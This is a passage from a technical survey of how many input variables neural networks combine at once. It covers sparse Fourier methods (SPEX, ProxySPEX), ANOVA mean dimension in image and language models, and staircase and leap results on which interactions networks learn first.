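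The details depend on how the researchers built the graphs. They linked each atom in EGNN's input to its eight nearest neighbors, and on another set of molecules the curve had a spike at nine atoms. They also deleted atoms instead of masking them, and counted the pair as part of the context. Even so, the curve is evidently not always U-shaped, and training can produce a peak in the middle when that helps with the task.

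### Networks trained to favor one context size

Deng and colleagues showed that training can also change the curve in image networks. They took the network's output with a larger share of the patches visible and subtracted a scaled version of its output with a smaller share visible. One added penalty trained the network to classify images from this difference, which strengthened interactions at the chosen context sizes. Another trained it to be unable to do so, which weakened them. Averaging therefore doesn't always produce a deep dip, because a network can learn effects that stay consistent across medium-sized contexts.

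The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs for AlexNet, and accuracy under attack for a five-layer network that classifies tabular data. The attacks are small changes to an input, designed to cause errors. Deng and colleagues used different, mostly stronger penalties for the attack tests than for the photographs.

| Context sizes favored | CIFAR-10 photographs | Tiny-ImageNet photographs | Census data, under attack | TV data, under attack |
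|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (normal training) | 88.5% | 56.0% | 38.2% | 27.0% |
| small | 87.0% | 58.7% | 42.4% | 29.8% |
| medium | 86.7% | 53.9% | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| large | 88.7% | 56.1% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs differed by less than three percentage points from that of normal training, so networks with quite different curves can evidently classify about equally well. Accuracy under attack differed much more, especially on the census data. Deng and colleagues conclude that interactions in large contexts make a network fragile, though they acknowledge that context size doesn't fully determine robustness. A normally trained network also has strong interactions in large contexts, yet it withstood attacks better than the network trained to favor medium contexts, by a wide margin on the census data and a small one on the TV data.

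The 2025 paper adds that networks favoring small contexts generalize better, meaning their performance drops less from training data to new data. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the gap in loss (a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes most) was 0.38 for the small-context network, 0.58 for the normally trained network and 0.76 for the large-context network. Yet the small-context network was not more accurate on new CIFAR-10 images. The penalty used to train it rewards uncertain predictions, which could narrow the gap in loss regardless of how the interactions change.

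Deng and colleagues also compared masking patches at random with masking the same number of patches around the edges, which leaves the center of the picture intact. Networks that favored large contexts did much better with an intact center, which they take as evidence that these networks use the overall structure of an object. Smaller interactions could also explain this result. If half the patches are masked at random, any particular group of three neighboring patches stays fully visible about one time in eight, while masking only the edges keeps every such group in the center visible.

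## Finding interactions in long prompts

A film review can have several hundred words, far too many to run a network on every possible combination of masked words. Even listing the possible interactions is impractical, since a text of 1,000 words has more than 8 trillion groups of five words. In tests by Kang and colleagues, fitting every interaction among up to four words or sentences was feasible only for inputs of at most 15 words or sentences, and fitting every pairwise interaction was feasible only for inputs of at most 63.

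SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX avoid listing every possible interaction by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and searching for those directly. Fourier coefficients show how much of the output's variance comes from interactions of each order, so the results are direct evidence of how much of a model's behavior depends on interactions among more than four variables.

### How SPEX isolates one coefficient

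Take four words from the film review: "acting", "never", "fails" and "impress". They have 16 maskings and 16 Fourier coefficients. Now tie "acting" to "never" and "fails" to "impress", so that we always keep or mask the two words in a pair together. Only four maskings remain. Since "acting" and "never" now come and go together, the outputs can't separate the coefficient for "acting" and "fails" from the one for "never" and "fails". The 16 coefficients collapse into four sums:

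| Sum | Sets of words whose coefficients it contains |
|---|---|
| A | no words; acting + never; fails + impress; all four |
| B | acting; never; acting + fails + impress; never + fails + impress |
| C | fails; impress; acting + never + fails; acting + never + impress |
| D | acting + fails; acting + impress; never + fails; never + impress |

Suppose sum D is 1.0. If large coefficients are rare, the 1.0 probably comes from only one of the four sets. To find out which, we run the same maskings again with "acting" reversed, masking it where we kept it before and keeping it where we masked it. This flips the sign of every coefficient whose set includes "acting". The sum stays at 1.0, so the set doesn't include "acting". Reversing either "never" or "fails" alone changes the sum to −1.0, while reversing "impress" changes nothing. The coefficient therefore belongs to the set containing "never"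 and "fails".

This takes 12 of the 16 maskings, so it saves little with four words. It saves far more on long texts, because the number of sums needed grows with the number of large coefficients rather than the number of possible sets.

In the toy case, each pair of words has one on-off switch. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues used eight switches and linked each word to a random combination of them. Whether a word stays in the text depends on whether an odd or even number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 sums. SPEX repeats this with two more random assignments, so sets that share a sum in one assignment usually fall in different sums in another. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX continues until it can't identify any more.

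Reversing one word at a time would take 1,000 repeats for a 1,000-word text. SPEX reverses many words at once, and the sign then shows whether the unknown set contains an odd or even number of the reversed words. It chooses the groups with a BCH code, a type of code developed to correct errors in digital messages. With 55 groups, every set of up to five words in a text of up to 1,992 words produces a different pattern of signs. The version with nothing reversed brings the total to 56, so a 1,992-word text takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs.

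Smaller coefficients in the same sum can make some of the signs wrong. The code can correct some of these errors, but fewer for larger sets. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, which they set to five. SPEX can thus identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but it is sure to identify a group of five only if every sign is right. A group of six exceeds the limit even with no errors.

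### When the assumption of sparsity holds

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if large coefficients are not rare. As evidence that such coefficients are rare, they cite the experiments on ten-word maskings by Qihan Ren and colleagues, among other work. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports a few strong interactions and a great many close to zero for 20 inputs to each of several language models.

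However, Qihan Ren and colleagues measured dividends, and sparse dividends don't guarantee sparse Fourier coefficients. An AND of ten words has one nonzero dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. The evidence therefore supports SPEX's assumption only if the strong dividends also involve few words.

Searching for the dividends themselves would avoid this problem. Some of the same researchers tried this in 2024, but according to Kang and colleagues, the method failed in practice because dividends amplify noise.

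### Decision trees as a stand-in

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute with a large model, but ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues keep or mask each word at random, record the model's outputs, and fit boosted decision trees to them. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers then extract the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.

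The invented scores for the film review illustrate the extraction. Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" masked, the score is +0.5 without "fails" and −1.0 with it, and half the difference (the first score minus the second) is 0.75. With "never" kept, the scores are −0.5 without "fails" and +2.0 with it, and half the difference is −1.25. The average of these two results, −0.25, is the coefficient for "fails" alone. Half the difference between them, 1.0, is the coefficient for the pair, which is a quarter of the interaction of 4.0, as the conversion formula requires. When there are many trees, their coefficients are added together.

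The tree-fitting algorithm picks each split by how much it immediately improves the fit. If two words matter only through an XOR, splitting on either one alone improves nothing, so the algorithm has no basis for making the first split. The method therefore depends on large interactions occurring alongside smaller ones among the same words.

### Do large interactions come with their subsets?

Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the sets with the k largest coefficients and, for each set, remove one member at a time. The set's score is the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list, and the direct subset rate is the average score. Suppose the list contains the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set scores 1 by convention. The sets {1} and {2} also score 1, because removing their only member leaves the empty set. The set {1, 3}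 scores ½, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The rate is therefore 7/8.

The rate, calculated from coefficients that SPEX had found, was consistently above 80 percent for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. In almost every case, a set could also be built up from nothing, one member at a time, with every intermediate set on the list. Learning theorists call such a sequence a staircase.

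The rate is less impressive than it looks, partly because a single word scores 100 percent whenever the empty set is on the list, as it normally is. If half the list were single words, the larger sets would need to average only 60 percent for the overall rate to reach 80 percent. The Fourier basis also creates subsets that raise the rate. If a model checks only whether five particular words are all present, all 32 subsets of those words have equally large coefficients, and a list of these subsets scores 100 percent. A high rate therefore doesn't show that the smaller groups matter separately, though it does mean that trees can find the larger ones.

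Simulations confirm that boosted trees need the smaller subsets to find a large interaction. Butler and colleagues built functions from ten random groups of five players. When all the smaller subsets of each group also had coefficients, boosted trees were much more accurate than an additive fit, a random forest or a small neural network. When only the groups of five had coefficients, the boosted trees did poorly. ProxySPEX is therefore most likely to miss isolated fifth-order interactions like these.

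### Predictions from a short list

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four tasks, including HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph.

| Task | Model | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews | DistilBERT, a small language model | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | a Llama 3 model | 64–128 sentences |
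| DROP | a Llama 3 model | 256–512 words |
| Matching images to captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words |

The main text of *ProxySPEX* names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix names the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that Kang and colleagues used, so the model's size is uncertain.

The researchers measured faithfulness as an R-squared on new random maskings. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful, on average, than an additive fit with one weight per player. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs, but the additive fit did not. For the reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set of trees. On these two tasks, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, though it still took about a third of the time for reviews and a fifth for images.

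SPEX also produced short lists, averaging 82 coefficients for reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words. Its R-squared was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for an additive fit. But a standard DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so much of these reviews may never have reached the model.

For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than those of two third-order indices. However, an interaction gets a perfect score even if it consists of a single marked sentence. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also objects that the human annotations are a flat set, which leaves open whether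 SPEX's combinations suit the way people think.

Another example is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92 percent of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence that SPEX found words that matter, but showing that the interaction really has order four would also require replacing smaller groups, such as only "pulling" and "lever".

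Llama 3.2 was wrong about as often as GPT-4o mini, but its interactions were different. One was among the words "you haven't yet", in a final sentence about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 12 to 21 percent. So the same mistake can come from different interactions in different models.

### How much of the output lies at each order

The clearest evidence on order comes from methods that Kang and colleagues included only for comparison. Faith-Banzhaf scores with a maximum order of four miss only the variance that belongs to higher orders, apart from errors in estimating the scores. The table shows R-squared for each maximum order, wherever the calculation was feasible:

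| Input | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
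| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.57 |

In DistilBERT's judgments of short film reviews, interactions of order five or more account for less than 1 percent of the variance, so almost all of it comes from parts small enough for a person to examine.

For short HotpotQA inputs, terms involving up to four sentences leave 16 percent of the variance unexplained. Estimation error can explain only a little of this, because an input of 15 sentences has 1,941 such terms and the researchers had more than 20,000 runs to fit them. The questions don't require larger groups of sentences, since people can answer each one from at most three.

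Some of the missing variance may follow no rule. If Llama's output varies haphazardly from one masking to the next, that variation spreads evenly over all the coefficients. With 12 sentences, 81 percent of the possible sets contain more than four sentences, so most of the haphazard variation would look like high-order interaction. But SPEX reached 0.87 with only about 108 coefficients, none above order five. To beat the best fourth-order fit, it must have found some fifth-order interactions strong enough to stand out. The margin is only three percentage points, and estimation error could account for part of it.

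The fits are harder to interpret for longer HotpotQA inputs, those with 16 to 31 sentences. SPEX did worse than the third-order fit on these, so its short list of interactions must have left out many small ones of order three or less, and the variance it didn't explain can't all come from high-order interactions.

### The cap at order five

In SPEX, Kang and colleagues set t, an approximate bound on the order of interactions, to five because most large coefficients have an order below five. With that setting, the decoder cannot return a group of six or more, however strong its interaction is. SPEX's results could therefore hardly have contradicted Butler and colleagues' description of influential interactions as typically involving only a small subset of the input. The direct subset rates have the same cap, because they use SPEX's output.

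ProxySPEX has a looser limit on order. Butler and colleagues use cross-validation (testing on data held back from the fit) to choose between trees with a maximum depth of three, a maximum depth of five, and no maximum. Depth caps order, as in ProxySHAP, so only the trees with no maximum can contain interactions above order five. The number of coefficients in such a tree can grow as fast as 4 to the power of its depth. Thies and colleagues object that ProxySPEX therefore has to discard many coefficients, which reduces accuracy, and that even exact coefficients would describe the trees instead of the model. Butler and colleagues also warn that if the trees predict the model poorly, their interactions may not represent its reasoning.

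Random masking also makes large groups of words look less important than they may be in the original prompt. A random masking of a 1,000-word text nearly always keeps between 450 and 550 words, and ten particular words all remain in only one masking out of 1,024. Suppose a model adds one point to its score when all ten are present, and one point when a single different word is present. The two rules contribute equally to the score of the original prompt, but over random maskings the single word accounts for about 256 times as much variance. A high R-squared therefore doesn't rule out a large interaction that matters a great deal in the original prompt.

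Both groups of researchers also tested nearly intact prompts by removing only the few words or sentences that a method ranked as most influential. Removing those chosen by a method that accounts for interactions generally changed the output more than removing those chosen by an additive fit, by more than 20 percent for ProxySPEX. This confirms that interactions matter in nearly complete texts, but it doesn't measure how many words or sentences interact at once.

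The choice of tasks also matters. Reviews and HotpotQA questions seldom require combining more than three or four pieces of text. DROP questions may require counting or sorting many facts, and the short lists of interactions fit worst there. SPEX's R-squared on DROP was between 0.48 and 0.67, depending on the length of the text. The unexplained third to half of the variance could come from high-order interactions or from many weak low-order ones that SPEX left out.

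Follow-up work in 2026 has done more to improve the estimates than to extend them to stronger models. Thies and colleagues included DistilBERT and CLIP in their tests of ProxySHAP, and the April 2026 overview by Butler and colleagues uses GPT-4o mini again. None of these studies tests a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The evidence that language models are low-order therefore comes from small models and fairly simple tasks.

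An experimenter could measure the share of the variance at each order without finding any individual interaction. They could take a random masking, choose 10 percent of the words at random, and randomly decide again whether to keep each one. Over many such pairs of maskings, the correlation between the model's two outputs equals the sum of each order's share of the variance times 0.9 to the power of that order. The contribution from single words is therefore reduced to 90 percent of their share, from fifth-order interactions to 59 percent, and from twentieth-order interactions to 12 percent. Repeating this with other percentages of words would show roughly how much of the variance belongs to low and high orders. The method doesn't assume sparsity and has no cap at order five, but it would also count haphazard variation as high-order interaction.

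## The average order of interactions across a whole dataset

A list of the interactions in one film review may not apply to the next. To describe how a model behaves in general, statisticians use the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which Wassily Hoeffding set out for functions in 1948. It starts from a distribution of inputs and divides the variance of the output among every possible set of input variables. The mean dimension is the average number of variables in these sets, weighted by each set's share of the variance. Researchers have measured it in several kinds of image network.

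### From variance to an average order

ANOVA averages over inputs instead of masking them. To find the effect of one input, we hold it at some value, average the output over random values of all the others, and subtract the overall average. For a pair, we hold both inputs fixed, average over the rest, and subtract the overall average and the two single effects. Lippert, Potts and Ullrich (2021) continue this way in *Fast Hyperbolic Wavelet Regression meets ANOVA*, so that every set of inputs has its own term.

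If the inputs are independent, the ANOVA terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. When each input is a coin toss, these variances are the squared Fourier coefficients. ANOVA also covers inputs with many possible values, such as the brightness of a pixel.

The mean dimension weights each order by its share of the variance:

mean dimension = Σ |u| · σ²(u) / σ², summed over every nonempty set u

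Here |u| is the number of inputs in the set, σ²(u) is the variance of its term, and σ² is the variance of the output. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1. For an AND of three random bits, orders one, two and three account for 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of the variance, so the mean dimension is (3 + 6 + 3)/7 = 12/7, or about 1.71.

An image with 784 pixels has more than 10²³⁶ sets of pixels, but we can find the mean dimension without calculating a term for each set. We draw a random image, record the output, redraw one pixel, and record the output again. Only the terms that include this pixel can change, and half the average squared change in the output equals the total variance of those terms. If we do this for every pixel and add the results, a term of order three is counted three times, once for each of its pixels. The sum therefore weights each term's variance by its order, as the formula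 requires, and computing it takes only 784 averages.

This method gives the same answer for the AND of three bits. Redrawing one bit changes the output only if the other two bits are both 1 (probability 1/4) and the new bit differs from the old one (probability 1/2). The average squared change is therefore 1/8, and half of that is 1/16. The three bits together give 3/16, and dividing this by the variance of the output, 7/64, gives 12/7.

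### A classifier of handwritten digits

*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) reports an early measurement of this kind on a small convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network correctly classified 98.5 percent of 10,000 images it had not been trained on. The paper mainly studies how to arrange the redraws. The most efficient arrangement it tests, called winding stairs, changes one pixel after another and uses each output in two comparisons, so it takes about half as many runs as drawing a fresh pair of images each time.

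The method requires pixels to be independent, which they aren't in images of real digits. Hoyt and Owen therefore generated artificial images from 13 distributions. In one, each pixel was randomly black or white, and in another, each was a random shade of gray. For a third, they drew each pixel separately from the values it takes across all the real images, and for each of the other ten, they did the same using only the images of one digit.

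The network has ten outputs, one per digit, so there were 130 estimates. For the raw scores, all were between 1.35 and 1.92. Hoyt and Owen concluded that the network uses pixels "mostly one or two or three at a time". The final step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities, for which the estimates were much higher. Most were between about 3 and 20, and about five in six were above four. Two were 936 and 4,109, which is impossible because the images have only 784 pixels. Both were for the probability of a "1", which varied so little on random images that dividing by its variance was unreliable.

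Softmax raises the order because it begins by exponentiating the scores, which turns sums into products. This matters little to someone trying to understand the network, because they can study the ten raw scores and then apply softmax, which is a short, known formula.

The low values for the raw scores may not reflect anything the network learned. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) measured small untrained networks with random parameters and 200 random inputs. The average mean dimension was 1.86 with one common activation function (the nonlinear step applied after each layer) and 1.05 with another, so a value below 2 can occur without training. The artificial images are also very different from real digits, because sampling neighboring pixels separately breaks up the pen strokes.

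### What the average can hide

An AND of three inputs has a mean dimension within the range that Hoyt and Owen measured, although people wouldn't normally describe it as a rule about one or two inputs. An AND of k random bits has a mean dimension of (k/2)/(1 − 2⁻ᵏ), which is about 5 for ten bits. The average is only about half the number of inputs because the Fourier expansion of an AND has many terms that involve fewer inputs.

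Functions with nearly the same mean dimension can also differ greatly in how much of their variance lies above order four:

| Function of random bits | Mean dimension | Share of variance above order four |
|---|---|---|
| AND of three inputs | 1.71 | 0% |
| Additive function plus a parity of 10 inputs, which contributes 8% of the variance | 1.72 | 8% |
| AND of ten inputs | 5.00 | 62% |
| Additive function plus a parity of 100 inputs, which contributes 4% of the variance | 4.96 | 4% |

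A person could follow everything in the first function and all but 8 percent of the second. That 8 percent would be an interaction of order ten. The last two functions have a mean interaction order above the human limit, but one of them is almost entirely additive.

The mean limits how much of the variance can come from high-order interactions. Every term has an order of at least one, so if a share p of the variance has order five or more, the mean is at least 1 + 4p. With a mean of 1.35, at most 9 percent of the variance can be above order four, and with a mean of 1.92, at most 23 percent can be. Hoyt and Owen also say that the digit network can't have any meaningfully large interactions among 100 or more pixels. The same reasoning supports this, since with a mean of 1.92, less than 1 percent of the variance can come from such interactions.

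Only the share of the variance above order four would settle whether people could follow the interactions. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) define the share at each order to calculate the mean dimension, but they plot the mean instead. Hoyt and Owen don't report the shares either.

### Larger image networks and correlated pixels

To measure networks on real data instead of artificial images, Hahn and colleagues took an image from the dataset, replaced one feature with the same feature from another randomly chosen image, and recorded the change in the output. This works well when the features are independent. They trained a network on a three-input formula with a known mean dimension of 1.24 and estimated the network's mean dimension at 1.241.

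When pixels are correlated, the same procedure can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose two neighboring pixels are each black (0) or white (1) with equal chance, and they match 90 percent of the time. A network that subtracts one from the other, as a simple edge detector does, is additive, so its mean dimension should be 1. Because the pixels usually match, the output has a variance of only 0.1. Swapping in pixels from other images breaks this correlation, and each pixel contributes 0.25 to the sum. The estimate is therefore 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the network adds the pixels instead, the estimate is 0.56, which is below 1, the lowest possible mean dimension.

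To reduce this problem, Hahn and colleagues used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across the dataset. They added a layer before the trained network to convert these strengths back into pixels. The network's outputs stay the same, but the experimenter can now change one pattern at a time. The output they studied was the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class.

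They tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Estimated mean dimension | Errors on new images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |

They also compared ResNets of different depths. The estimate rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, and was about 8 with both 101 and 152. Error rates on new images were between 21 and 22.5 percent at every depth, so the deeper networks had higher-order interactions without being clearly more accurate.

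If these estimates are right, DenseNet and the ResNets must have some interactions of order five or more, since a function with none can't have a mean above four. But the mean alone isn't enough to tell how much of the variance these interactions account for. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so a mean of 7.91 could in theory occur with as little as 0.13 percent of the variance above order four, though this is very unlikely.

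Uncorrelated features can still depend on each other. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their averages for individual layers of LeNet-5 are as low as 0.79, although a true mean dimension can't be below 1. Changing the features also changes what the order measures. A rule that checks whether one pixel is bright has order one in pixels. But that pixel's brightness is a sum over many patterns, so the same rule can have a high order when the patterns are the inputs. An average of eight patterns therefore doesn't mean the network combines eight pixels or eight parts of an object.

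A more recent approach extends ANOVA itself to dependent inputs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical way to calculate the terms in this case. When inputs are dependent, each term is guaranteed to be uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller subsets of its variables, so the variance no longer splits cleanly among the orders. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, low-order terms often captured most of the signal.

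### Networks that only just fit their training data

Demyanenko and colleagues avoid correlated pixels by setting every input to −1 or +1 at random, and call the resulting measure the Boolean mean dimension. They used it to study double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and falls again as networks get larger. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training examples.

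They began with a simple model in which only the last layer is trained, because its mean dimension can be calculated exactly. The training labels came from an additive rule, which checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. With little regularization (a penalty on large parameters), the mean dimension peaked at exactly the same network size as the error. As the network grew further, the mean dimension slowly fell toward 1, the value for the additive rule. The interactions at the peak therefore came from how a network of that size had to enlarge its parameters to fit the examples, not from the rule that produced the labels. Anyone who extracted those interactions to learn about the data would have been misled.

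The same peak appeared in networks trained on handwritten digits and in ResNet-18 networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10. For most of these tests, the researchers deliberately mislabeled some training images, which makes double descent easier to see. With correct labels, the simple model trained to tell odd digits from even ones had a weaker peak in error but still a clear peak in mean dimension. Changing the distribution of the random inputs rescaled the curve but didn't move the peak.

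Networks with a high mean dimension also tended to make fragile predictions. Demyanenko and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and reversed the sign of randomly chosen pixels until the answer changed. Answers from networks near the peak changed after the fewest reversals. In another test, they trained networks on random labels before training them on the correct ones. The longer this first stage lasted, the higher the final mean dimension and the more errors the network made on new images.

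These results suggest that making a network larger can lower the average order of its interactions, while Hahn and colleagues found higher averages in deeper networks. All three networks in their main comparison fit their training data perfectly, so the difference isn't due to some networks being too small to fit it. Hahn and colleagues changed the depth and design of the networks, while Demyanenko and colleagues changed the width, and the two groups used different inputs. Measuring one set of networks both ways would show which of these differences matters.

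### Measurements on language models

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied ANOVA to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt describes a conference that runs from one month to another, then gives a third month and asks for the month that makes an equal interval. For January, March and May, the answer is July. The researchers used all 1,728 combinations of the three months, each in ten versions of the surrounding text. The model ranked the correct month first 62 percent of the time and in its top three 85 percent of the time.

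The answer depends on all three months. If the months are chosen at random, knowing any two leaves all twelve answers equally likely, so the dependence is entirely of order three. Arora and colleagues split the activity at the last word of the prompt, after each of the model's 32 layers, into terms for single months, pairs and all three together. In the middle layers, the term for the first two months was organized by the interval between them. Around layers 17 and 18, this term began to shrink, and the term for all three grew sharply and became organized by the answer.

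They then removed individual terms and let the model continue. Removing the term for the first two months did the most damage around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way term did the most from about layer 18. Removing the first pair's term at layer 15 also prevented the three-way term from developing later. The terms for the other two pairs were just as neatly organized by the interval between their months, but removing them made almost no difference. An interaction that stands out in a model's activity may therefore have no effect on its answer.

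The model calculates the interval between the first two months and then combines it with the third month. The interval is a helpful intermediate variable, like the running tally for the lamp, because it lets a person follow a third-order dependence as two simpler steps. But only three words varied, so the experiment couldn't have found an interaction of order four or more.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, come closer to measuring high orders. They disturb all the inputs slightly at once and compare the outputs before and after, much like the test that randomly re-masks part of a prompt. A stable output limits how large the high-order terms can be. With inputs of 256 tokens, the weight of terms of degree 15 or more was at most 0.0005 for GPT-2, about 0.016 for Gemma, and 0.02 for BERT and RoBERTa. A term's degree is at least the number of variables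 in it, so these limits also apply to interactions among 15 or more variables. Each token is represented by many numbers, and each number is a separate variable.

The limits look very low, partly because Haris and colleagues divide by the average squared output, which includes its constant part, instead of the variance. If the output is nearly constant, the high-order terms will have a tiny weight even if they cause most of the variation. Their formula can't give a limit below one fifteenth (6.7 percent) of the variance, even for an additive function, and the four limits may be much higher as shares of the variance.

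The same paper reports that only five to ten of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and that the first and last tokens mattered most. Ten is the most that could each have that share, but even five would together have at least half of the influence. This suggests that the outputs depend mainly on a few tokens, though it doesn't show whether those tokens act separately or together.

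The formula that Haris and colleagues use also works for order five, but the limit it gives could then be no lower than a fifth of the variance. A tighter estimate would require using outputs at several noise levels and dividing by the variance.

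## Which orders of interaction networks learn first

Networks usually learn interactions among a few variables early in training and interactions among many variables later, if at all. This affects how far results from small models carry over to large ones. If high-order interactions take more training and data to learn, larger models may have many more of them. If they come mostly from memorizing individual examples, models that learn from more data should rely on them less.

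### Why a lone high-order interaction is hard to learn

Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a lamp is on when an odd number of three particular switches are up. Someone who doesn't know which three matter sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is on for each. There are 161,700 groups of three switches. Each example rules out about half of the wrong groups that remain, so 25 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. The search is slow, however, because identifying only some of the three switches doesn't improve predictions. Someone who knows two of them still predicts the lamp correctly only half the time.

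Computer scientists call this problem a sparse parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the lack of feedback also limits gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. If k of n inputs matter and some labels are randomly wrong, the number of computing steps must grow at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k, whatever the network's design.

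Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate how strong the gradient's signal is at the start of training. For a parity of k among d inputs, the signal is around d^(−(k−1)/2) for each input that matters and d times weaker for each of the others. With 100 inputs and k = 4, that is 0.001 against 0.00001. An average over N random examples has an error of about 1/√N, so a signal of 0.001 can be detected only after about a million examples. Training takes about d^(k−1) steps, so with 100 inputs, each additional variable in the parity makes training about 100 times longer.

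Networks can still learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits among 10 to 30. All fifteen of their main configurations succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, given a suitable learning rate. The error usually stayed near 50 percent for most of the training, then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues conclude that the network makes steady progress toward the right inputs long before its error improves. If it were searching blindly, some runs would probably have finished unusually early by luck, but none of a million did. The finishing time also depended mainly on the network's random starting parameters, not on which examples it saw.

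### Staircases and leaps

A high-order interaction is much easier to learn when lower-order ones lead up to it. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 and the network has to learn

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first term depends on one input, so its signal is strong and the network finds x₁ quickly. Only one variable in the second term is then still unknown, which leaves 99 candidates instead of 4,950 pairs. After the network finds x₂, it can find x₃ the same way.

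Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, prove that a wide two-layer network can learn this function from a number of examples proportional to d, but cannot learn x₁x₂x₃ alone that quickly. In general, such networks can learn a function this quickly only if its Fourier terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. They can learn nearly all functions that meet this condition, except some unusually symmetric ones.

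In 2023, Abbe and colleagues extended the idea to functions with missing steps. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that the network has to find at once, when it takes the terms in the best possible order. They conjecture that a leap of L takes about d^(L−1) steps, and never fewer than about d. The leaps below follow from the definition, and the step counts leave out constant and logarithmic factors:

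| Function | Highest order | Leap | Steps | Steps with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ | 1 million |

They also trained a network with 100 inputs on a function whose terms had orders 1, 5, 9 and 14. The network learned the terms one after another, and the error plateaued before each new one. The largest leap was five, so the theory predicts about 100⁴ steps, compared with about 100¹³ for a parity of 14 inputs with no smaller terms.

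An AND of ten inputs has a leap of only one, because its Fourier expansion includes a term for every smaller group of those inputs. A network should therefore learn such a ten-item checklist far more easily than a parity of ten inputs, although both have order ten. The high direct subset rate that Butler and colleagues found in language models is consistent with staircase learning, but checklists alone could also produce it.

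Abbe and colleagues prove the conjecture only for some functions of normally distributed inputs, with a modified form of training. They also assume that the inputs are independent, which words and pixels are not. Barak and colleagues point out that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have certain other distributions.

### Functions that depend on every token

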